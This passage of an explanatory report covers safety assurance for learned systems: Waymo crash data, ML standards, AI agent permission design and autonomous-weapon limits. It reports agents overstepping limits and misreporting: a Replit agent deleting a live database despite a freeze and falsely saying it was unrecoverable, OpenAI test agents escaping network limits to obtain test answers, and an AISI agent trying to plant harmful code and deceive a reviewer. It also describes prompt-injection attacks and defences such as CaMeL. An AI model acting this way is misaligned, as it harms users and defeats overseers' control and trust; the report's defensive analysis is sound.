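The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow.

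Waymo made this comparison itself, but it did not choose which crashes to count, because federal rules require it to report them. It also publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the same approach in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles.

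The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. For the "any injury" outcome, it also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the expected number of these crashes would fall to about 700, and the reduction would be smaller but still 74 per cent.

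Average drivers include drunk drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts a study of insurance claims, conducted by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, that addressed the difference in cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models. There is no comparable benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

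The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404 for human drivers. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48 per cent, and these make up almost half its injury crashes. The figures do not show which vehicle hit the other, but a driverless car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

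Deaths are still too rare to compare. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over Waymo's mileage. A fleet twice as safe would be expected to cause one or two, and chance could easily hide the difference. Waymo therefore gives no separate figure for deaths. Its mileage is just short of the 275 million miles without a death in RAND's calculation, so even a perfect record would barely have shown that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. As indirect evidence, Waymo cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

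The record combines every version of the software that has driven without a person on board. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a firm conclusion about any one version. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect on road safety, but the result is weaker evidence about next month's release, which may contain retrained networks. The record also reflects the whole system, including the car's conventional parts and the remote staff, on city streets with almost no snow.

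Other companies' records are harder to judge. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often the others' cars crash, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files reports. That can show which situations make up a larger or smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, but not whether its cars are safer.

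Waymo writes that it decides whether to release software using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. A new learned component has no crash record yet, so anyone introducing one also has to base the decision on a safety case.

### Building the evidence step by step

Suppose engineers want a neural network to detect pedestrians for a car's automatic brakes. They first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving these limits from recorded data by a repeatable calculation, which the car can also use to detect when it is leaving them. But recorded data show only which conditions have occurred, so the engineers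 still have to show that the network works in all of them.

The engineers then set requirements for the network. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop if there is a delay of 0.3 seconds and the brakes decelerate it at 6 metres per second squared. The engineers might therefore require the network to detect every pedestrian by 30 metres, missing no more than one in 10,000. They also need requirements for the data, because a network can have a high average score and still fail dangerously on one group. If wheelchair users make up 0.5 per cent of the test images, a network that misses all of them can still score 99.5 per cent.

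A sensible data requirement lists the combinations of conditions to cover. Four levels of light, three kinds of weather, five kinds of clothing and four postures make 240 combinations. By the test-time formula, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent in each combination takes about 300 examples without a miss, or 72,000 in total. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take 7.2 million. Engineers usually have to settle for strong evidence on average and weaker evidence for each combination, and the safety case should state whether its evidence applies to the average or to each combination.

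The team then trains the network, freezes its weights and records the data, settings and software used, because nobody can reproduce the version that passed without that record.

Verification needs data that played no part in training. Neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical, so putting one in the training set and the next in the test set makes the network look better than it is. Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose engineers test 20 versions on the same 1,000 images, and each version has a true miss rate of 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best-scoring version will probably miss only four or five, about half its true rate, and the engineers will choose it because of that score. A separate team should therefore hold the final verification data and release only the results.

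Once the network is in service, engineers check whether its inputs still resemble the verification data and investigate misses and false alarms. A new style of e-scooter or a replacement camera can raise the miss rate even if the network has not changed. When engineers retrain the network, they have to verify the new version on fresh data and retest the cases the old one handled correctly, since a version that performs better at night may make new errors by day.

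### Four sets of guidance

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) follows this sequence closely. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers write down a claim, the evidence for it and the argument connecting the two. AMLAS provides templates for these arguments but no threshold for accepting them, so a weak safety case can still follow the format.

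ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, serves a similar purpose for road vehicles. It extends two existing standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without any fault, for instance because a sensor's range is too short. A detector's failure to recognize an unusual pedestrian falls mainly under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 does not limit how critical the AI's task may be, and it leaves the developer to justify an acceptable error rate. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues ahead of a full standard and must later convert or withdraw.

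Aviation has moved more slowly and set firmer limits. EASA's guidance adds phases for training and learning assurance to the usual development process, in which engineers go from requirements to code and then to tests. Under the guidance, developers should provide evidence that the model will perform on new data and remain stable throughout its operational design domain, including at the edges. In June, EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue that covers reinforcement learning and aircraft operating with nobody present, and took comments until 12 August.

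EASA's first detailed draft specifications for trustworthy AI, proposed in November 2025, are narrower. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on the drone-regulation website 120magl, they cover AI that assists people or works under their oversight, and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning in service. A second proposal, applying the specifications to areas such as airworthiness and air traffic control, was due in 2026, but EASA did not list it when it summarised its work in September.

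SAE and EUROCAE, which write standards for American and European aviation, are jointly developing ARP6983/ED-324 as the detailed engineering standard. Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) explained in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* why existing documents were not enough. Only three of the documents they surveyed covered more than half of the draft's learning assurance objectives.

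Aviation grades software by the worst effect of its failure, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the seventh draft of their standard, describes a first issue limited to level C, where a failure has "major" effects, and to models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, and *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) confirms that it was unpublished on 2 October.

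| Guidance | Status in early October 2026 | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMLAS | Published 2021 | Learning in service; the safety case for the rest of the system |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Mopeds; systems unique to special vehicles; detailed guidance on AI development tools |
| EASA's proposed specifications | Proposed November 2025 | Potentially catastrophic failures; learning in service; operation without human oversight |
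| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft, due December 2026 | Anything above level C; learning in service; reinforcement learning; security; human factors |

The ceiling at level C keeps learned components out of the most critical functions only if the hazard assessment is right. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, the system that crashed two aircraft, as "major". With that rating, the draft standard would not have excluded a learned version of MCAS.

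One design may allow a network to do more critical work. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, applied it to simplified versions of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. Here too, a neural network replaces most of a large table of advice. The researchers compared the network's answer with the table at every entry and stored the correct advice for the entries it got wrong in a small second table. In flight, the computer checks the second table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. With networks that reproduced at least 97 per cent of the entries, this cut the storage needed for horizontal advice almost a thousandfold and still gave the correct answer at every entry in the original table.

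This is very strong evidence because the test covers every listed input. It does not cover values between grid points, which need a separate argument. An earlier version of the method used formal verification to cover whole regions of inputs, but for a more restricted set of encounters. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which does not exist for pedestrians.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

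Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, will require an outside assessment of machinery safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Manufacturers will not be allowed to certify these components themselves, even if they follow the harmonised standards.

Suppose a manufacturer replaces a press's light barrier with a camera and a network that recognises hands. If the network counts as self-evolving, an independent notified body has to assess it. If the manufacturer builds the network into the press instead of selling it separately, the assessment covers only the hand-detection system. This requirement doesn't apply to a learned controller that only schedules the press's work, because it performs no safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a financial reason to keep learned components out of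 protective equipment.

The Regulation also limits the authority of machines with self-evolving behaviour. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Its makers must design it so that it can record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year.

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover any component that got its behaviour from training, or only components that keep learning after sale, in which case a manufacturer could certify a network frozen before sale without outside assessment. The recitals support the broader reading, because they justify outside assessment partly by the opacity of such components and their dependence on data, and both remain when a network is frozen. Until the courts or the Commission settle the question, the cautious course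 is to have frozen networks assessed too.

### Redundancy between learned models

If one network cannot meet a strict requirement, a designer might use two and have the vehicle brake when either detects a pedestrian. If each network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million.

Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of a conventional program gives reason to doubt that versions fail independently. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million test inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

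A few difficult cases are enough to cause this. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 is hard to see, perhaps in dark clothing at night, and each network misses half of these. Suppose each also misses one in 2,000 of the rest. Each network's overall miss rate is then about one in 1,000. But they both miss a quarter of the hard cases, so the joint miss rate is about

10⁻³ × ½ × ½ = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴

or one in 4,000. The second network has reduced misses by a factor of four instead of 1,000, and a third would only double that. If either network can apply the brakes, the second also adds its own false alarms.

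Neural networks show the same tendency. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image classifiers with quite different architectures misclassified many of the same pictures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models improve.

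The language-model results come from examination questions, so their figures do not apply to pedestrian detectors. The results still make it unsafe to assume that networks bought from two suppliers will fail independently.

Engineers can measure the benefit of a second network by running it on the cases the first one missed. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it reduces misses by a factor of ten, it would have to catch about 30 of those cases in a row. If the first network misses one case in 1,000, finding 30 misses takes about 30,000 encounters, which is feasible for a large fleet. Showing a factor of 1,000 would take about 3 million encounters. A radar is more likely to pass this test than a second network using the same camera, although pedestrians reflect radar weakly.

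## Limiting the permissions of AI agents in software systems

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an AI agent as a model connected to tools and designed to act over many steps on its own. The model is usually a large language model, and the tools are ordinary programs it can call, such as one that runs a database query. With these tools, an agent can delete files, spend money and send messages, whereas a pedestrian detector only reports what it finds in front of a car. Large language models are too big for anyone to verify, so an agent's operators have to limit what its tools can do.

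### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should have only the permissions that the job requires. This limits the damage from any mistake, whether the cause is a bug, a deceived employee or a language model.

They also recommended starting with no permissions and adding those the job needs, instead of starting with all of them and removing the dangerous ones. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission that an agent needs, the agent's work fails and someone soon notices, but a dangerous permission left in place by mistake has no effect until the agent uses it.

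It can be hard to work out what a set of permissions allows. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an administrator who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could get access to a certain file has to check O'Hara's own access, then whether he can change the list of people with access, then whether he can change who controls that list, and so on. Suppose an AI agent may not delete customer records but may edit a script that runs every night with an administrator's permissions. The agent could delete the records by editing the script, so its effective authority (everything it can cause) is greater than its granted authority (what the administrator meant to give it).

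### The parts of a permission design

An agent needs its own identity, separate from any employee's account. If it works under an engineer's account, it has all the engineer's permissions, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the agent or the engineer deleted a table. Each of the agent's credentials (the passwords or digital keys that prove its identity) should give access to only one service and expire quickly, so that a leaked credential soon stops working.

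Administrators should grant read and write permissions separately. Much maintenance work needs only read access, but even that carries risk, because leaked data cannot be taken back. Network isolation helps prevent leaks by letting the agent's computer contact only a short list of addresses.

The agent can make changes in a staging area, a copy of the system where staff can inspect its work and discard it. Irreversible actions, such as paying a supplier or erasing data, need a separate program with its own credentials that acts only after a person or an independent check has approved the request. The agent can send requests to this program but lacks the credentials to carry them out itself. If people approve the requests, there must be few enough for them to read.

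Spending and rate limits cap the total damage, like the tank that measured out feed for the pressure vessel. For a rate limit,

maximum damage = permitted rate × time until access ends

If an agent may change 500 records an hour in a database of 200,000, and its credential expires after eight hours, it can damage at most 4,000 records, or 2 per cent. If the credential lasted 90 days and nobody noticed the damage, the agent could change every record five times. Ten agents with separate limits could damage 40,000 records in eight hours, so a single limit should cover all of them together.

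### An agent that maintains a company database

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to keep its customer database fast and tidy. The table lists the agent's tools, the worst harm each could cause, and a limit that prevents it.

| Tool | Worst outcome | Limit that removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query the data | Every customer's personal details leak | Queries run on a read-only copy with invented names, addresses and card numbers |
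| Change the structure of a table | The shop loses its current orders | The agent can change only a staging copy, and a separate gate applies approved changes to the live database |
| Remove old records | Records the shop needs are gone for good | The tool only hides records, and a separate gate erases them after 30 days if a member of staff approves |
| Manage backups | The last usable backup is gone | The tool can create backups, but the backup store refuses to delete any for 90 days |
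| Rent storage and computing power | The shop receives a ruinous bill | The cloud provider refuses orders above £50 a day |
| Email reports | Business data reach an outsider | The mail server accepts only five staff addresses from the agent's account |
| Read support tickets | A stranger's ticket gives the agent new orders | A design such as CaMeL, described below, keeps the ticket's text from choosing actions |

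In every row, something outside the language model enforces the limit. An instruction such as "never delete a backup" would not belong in the last column, because the model might not follow it. *GURU* likewise argues that controllability in engineering agents requires a check that can refuse an action, and that asking a model to be careful does not provide one.

Tools can also be more dangerous together than separately. In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can follow instructions in a stranger's message to send private data to an outside address. The shop's design blocks this both by removing personal details from the copy and by restricting where email can go.

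Under these limits, the agent cannot correct a misspelt address because it never sees a real one. It can still cause trouble by hiding records that staff need or by proposing a bad change that someone approves. The shop could probably tolerate hidden records, since staff can restore them. The risk of approving a bad change is a reason to test each change on the staging copy first.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

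A support ticket can contain text written to look like an instruction, and an agent that reads the ticket may follow it. This is called prompt injection. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model obey one part of its input and ignore instructions in another. He argues that a filter catching 99 per cent of attacks isn't good enough, because attackers will keep looking for the other 1 per cent.

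CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, assumes that injected text may fool a model and restricts what can follow. Suppose a manager asks the agent to email the monthly report to the person named in ticket 412. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A privileged model, which sees the manager's request but never the ticket, writes a short program that fetches the ticket, extracts the address, fetches the report and sends it.
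2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, the conventional software that runs the program, labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from the ticket keeps the ticket's label.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy and allows or refuses the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains that these policies are ordinary Python functions, so engineers can read and test them.

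An order in the ticket to delete a table has no effect, because the program has no deletion step and the model that wrote it never saw the ticket. The ticket could still trick the quarantined model into returning an attacker's address. Willison's 2023 proposal for dividing the work between two models had this weakness. In CaMeL, the address carries a label showing that it came from an untrusted source, so the policy can block the report or require the manager's approval before it is sent.

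The guarantee limits which actions the program can take but does not ensure that its data is true. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), outside data can affect which of the program's existing branches run but cannot add a new one. A false sales figure in a ticket can therefore still end up in the report.

Measurements of how much these limits reduce an agent's task performance vary widely. Most come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which hidden instructions try to divert an agent. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 per cent of the tasks, against 84 per cent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also calls its task performance comparable. But *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival design, reports a much larger reduction. In its tests, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an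 attack, while SecureClaw completed 59. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded.

The SecureClaw team had an interest in this result and had to adapt CaMeL's software to run the comparison. Some loss is to be expected, though, because CaMeL writes its program before the untrusted text is read. A request such as "do whatever ticket 412 asks" cannot work if the ticket's text is not allowed to determine the actions. A company considering CaMeL would have to measure the loss on its own tasks.

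All 629 attacks failed, which by the test-time formula supports a success rate below about one in 210, but only for similar attacks. The design is better evidence of security, because an attacker who thinks of a new wording still cannot reach the privileged model.

That argument fails when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that one protected agent can pass outside text to another as part of a request, and the second agent then treats the text as trusted. They therefore built a version of CaMeL that also keeps instructions and data apart between agents. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0 per cent with the new version. The researchers had already built an attack that got past separately protected agents, so the 0.2 per cent average offers little reassurance.

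Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies. Policies that are too cautious will require the user to approve more actions.

### Checking infrastructure changes before they run

CaMeL doesn't help when the agent makes the mistake itself. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space. It misunderstands a folder's name and deletes the only backups from which the company could restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files, and the command is valid.

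Under this proposal, the agent cannot run the command itself. It submits the proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and a signed record of what it observed. Several language models from different families then review the submission, each in a role such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read the relevant data but cannot change anything. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some reviewers have a veto. Only a separate gate can make the change, after it has checked the signed votes.

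He and Yu tested this on 500 scenarios modelled on real infrastructure work. A single reviewing model approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay ranged from 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk, which is much shorter than the delay from human review.

The safety figures leave out ambiguous scenarios, where a company might need the check most. The reviewers may also miss the same problems, a risk He and Yu try to reduce by requiring a mixture of model families. Repeated attempts to get a change approved weaken the panel, as they would a runtime monitor. If the panel's errors were independent, an unsafe change reworded 100 times would have a 26 per cent chance of being approved at least once.

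A backup store that refuses all deletions for 90 days would have prevented the accident in their example without anyone having to assess the deletion. A panel is more useful for changes that are sometimes right and sometimes disastrous, such as opening a firewall, because no fixed limit can separate the right changes from the disastrous ones.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it in eleven warnings in capital letters, but the warnings did not remove the agent's write access to the live data. The agent had that access because Replit used one database for both development and live use, which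 SaaStr had not realised.

The agent also wrongly stated that nobody could restore the data. According to Fortune (2025), SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, recovered it by hand, and Replit's chief executive said such a deletion "should never be possible". An operator should therefore know how to restore a system without asking the agent that damaged it.

Replit then separated the two databases. Its agent can now read live data through a copy but cannot change it, according to Replit's *Development and production databases*. The agent's structural changes reach the live database only when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and waits for approval. The agent can still affect live data if the user approves a bad change. For example, a user who does not confirm that a column was renamed loses its data.

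In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their usual refusals reduced. OpenAI (2026) says that the agents' network access was limited to installing software packages, but the software enforcing this limit had a flaw that nobody knew about, and the agents reached the open internet. They then reached the live database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained answers to the test. They also used accounts on four other services. The flaw therefore extended the agents' effective authority to another company's systems.

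Before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An alert limits an agent's authority only if a person or an automated system responds by cutting off access. Pausing the test automatically until someone had explained the alert would have delayed the research somewhat. OpenAI later concluded that the breach was as much an alignment failure, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a security failure, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

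The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem that same month. It had deliberately given agents open internet access for a hacking exercise, also with safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

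Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. This rate of about one run in five is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this elsewhere, because some of the tasks wrongly appeared impossible to solve by the intended route. The runs were also not independent, since some agents reused what earlier ones had left online.

No agent escaped from its test environment. AISI had granted internet access so agents could download tools, and had not anticipated that they would use it against people. Its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. However, the activity had begun three days earlier, and general security monitoring caught it only afterwards. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a run. It also says containment should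 not depend on whether a model respects its boundaries.

The two 2026 incidents show that an operator cannot determine an agent's effective authority from its permission settings. Both happened in tests with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they do not indicate how often agents exceed their permissions in ordinary use.

### What does not carry over from physical control

The barrier function for the tank worked because engineers had an equation for the liquid level. Engineers often have no such model of a company's software, so they can't calculate what will happen to billing if someone deletes a column that another program uses. *GURU* uses validated physics to make the final decision on consequential actions, but there is nothing comparable for a customer database. Engineers can often try a change on a copy of the software, which is an advantage over a chemical plant. But the copy has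 no real customers and no connection to other companies' systems, which might react to the change.

Software agents also lack an agreed safe state. Runtime assurance can hand the pressure vessel to a verified controller that keeps the pressure low, but stopping an agent halfway through reorganising a database may leave the shop unable to take orders. Databases partly solve this with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. However, cancelling a transaction does not unsend an email or reverse a payment. Engineers therefore have to choose a fallback for each task beforehand, such as restoring the last tested version and letting customers browse but not buy.

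The pressure vessel's controller could operate only a valve and a heater, so engineers could calculate the worst command it could give. An agent with a general command line can write and run new programs, and nobody can list everything those programs might do. Engineers can make the list of possible actions finite again by replacing the command line with a few narrow tools, as in the shop's table. However, the agent then cannot handle problems that its designers did not foresee, and the company may have wanted an agent for those problems.

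Failure probabilities are also less informative for software. A relief valve's PFD depends on the assumption that dangerous pressure rises occur independently of the valve's weaknesses. In software, an attacker or an agent pursuing a difficult goal may search for a check's weaknesses. If it finds one, a check that fails once in 10,000 random tests could fail every time, and other agents could reuse the method. A metal stop on a valve stem has no such weakness, and the shop's closest equivalent is a backup disk that someone unplugs and puts in a cupboard.

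## Limits on the authority of autonomous weapons

Nobody can undo a missile strike, so limits on a weapon's authority have to take effect before it fires. They also have to work when an enemy is trying to deceive the weapon.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. The Turkish news channel Anews notes that this definition depends on what the weapon does rather than what it looks like. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, and a remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot makes every decision about targets.

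The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. But the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. To comply, the user has to predict the weapon's effects reasonably well, and limits on its authority make this easier.

### Five limits and what they do

Suppose a drone circles over an area, looks for air-defence radars and dives into any it finds.

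| Limit | Example | What the user no longer has to predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target type | The drone may attack only listed types of military radar | How it would respond to people or ordinary vehicles |
| Area | It stays within 10 km² of desert | What is outside that area |
| Duration | It has fuel for 30 minutes | What will enter the area later in the day |
| Number of engagements | It can attack once | The effect of repeating a mistake |
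| Means to deactivate it | The operator can order it to crash on empty ground | Changes that the operator notices in time |

A simple formula shows how much the limits on area and duration can achieve:

expected mistaken attacks = p × A × (n + mT)

Here A is the area in square kilometres and T is the time in hours. Each square kilometre starts with n civilian objects that resemble a target and gains m more every hour. The drone attacks each of these objects with probability p.

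If n is 0.2, m is 0.1 and p is 1 per cent, a drone that searches 100 km² for six hours encounters 80 such objects and makes 0.8 mistaken attacks on average. If it searches 10 km² for half an hour, it encounters 2.5 objects and makes 0.025 mistaken attacks. Limiting the search area and time therefore reduces the average number of mistaken attacks by a factor of 32 without any change to the recognition software.

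The user may be badly wrong about p, especially if a learned component has to recognise objects unlike its training data. In the worst case, with p equal to 1, the longer mission could produce 80 mistaken attacks and the shorter one two or three. A limit of one engagement would reduce the maximum to one on either mission. But this limit applies to each drone, so a commander who launches 50 drones has allowed up to 50 attacks.

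Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. A small fuel tank limits the flight time whatever the software does. An area limit usually depends on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or falsify, so the drone should stop attacking when its position is uncertain. Deactivation needs a radio link, which an enemy can also jam, so a drone that loses contact should default to a safe action, such as abandoning the attack. The limit on target type is the weakest if it relies on the drone's own software to identify radars.

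### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can fire automatically or wait for its crew to decide. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The software was conventional, but the crews had left much of the work of identifying targets to it.

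On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the system had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew knew less than they should have about nearby air traffic.

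The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The rules limited the types of target the crew could fire at, and anti-radiation missiles were among those allowed. This limit failed because the crew relied on the system's own classification to apply it.

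On 2 April 2003, the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This arrangement suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

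The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. The Tornado case suggests that this alone would not be enough, because a person did decide to fire. The crew had a minute to act and little independent information, which left them prone to automation bias. They needed a better view of the airspace and narrower criteria for identifying threats, as well as the power to refuse to fire.

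### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

The Arms Control Association criticises the directive for not explaining what "appropriate levels" means. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and argues that the important judgement is the one people make before they deploy a weapon. It argues that the phrase human "in the loop" implies continuous supervision, which even existing conventional weapons do not have. It also argues that autonomous weapons will be critical in a Pacific war without reliable communications. If so, limits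 on where and how long a weapon can operate become more important, because nobody may be able to recall it.

The directive requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The tests should give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or request further input from the operator, a fallback like those engineers specify for other machines. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. The test-time formula implies that showing a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements would take about 3,000 realistic engagements without a mistake.

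Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. If the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures later change enough to fall outside the original approval, the weapon needs both reviews again. Retraining a network could be such a change.

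The directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including those that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they select only materiel targets. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles seems to fit this description. The exemption is reasonable because a person may be too slow to stop such attacks, but the Tornado's crew died when a Patriot battery fired in self-defence.

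According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, Congress also requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, and to give the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that requires the Pentagon to update the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, particularly one that shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

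NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision of the military's targeting doctrine, approved in April, describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It also reports that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the new passage is in a chapter about the future. The change would still move people from approving actions to watching for mistakes, so an attack would go ahead unless someone stopped it.

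### The Red Cross position and the case against new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others, Anews reports. The restrictions it proposed in 2021 resemble the five limits on the drone. They would limit the type of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and require human supervisors who can deactivate the weapon. The ICRC would also allow use only where there are no civilians.

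The ban on unpredictable weapons applies to warfare the principle that systems that are not fully understood should have limited authority. A user who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot know that an attack will be lawful. It is hard to decide how much unpredictability to allow. A drone that recognises targets unreliably may still have predictable effects over an empty stretch of sea, so a workable rule would have to assess the weapon together with the limits on its use.

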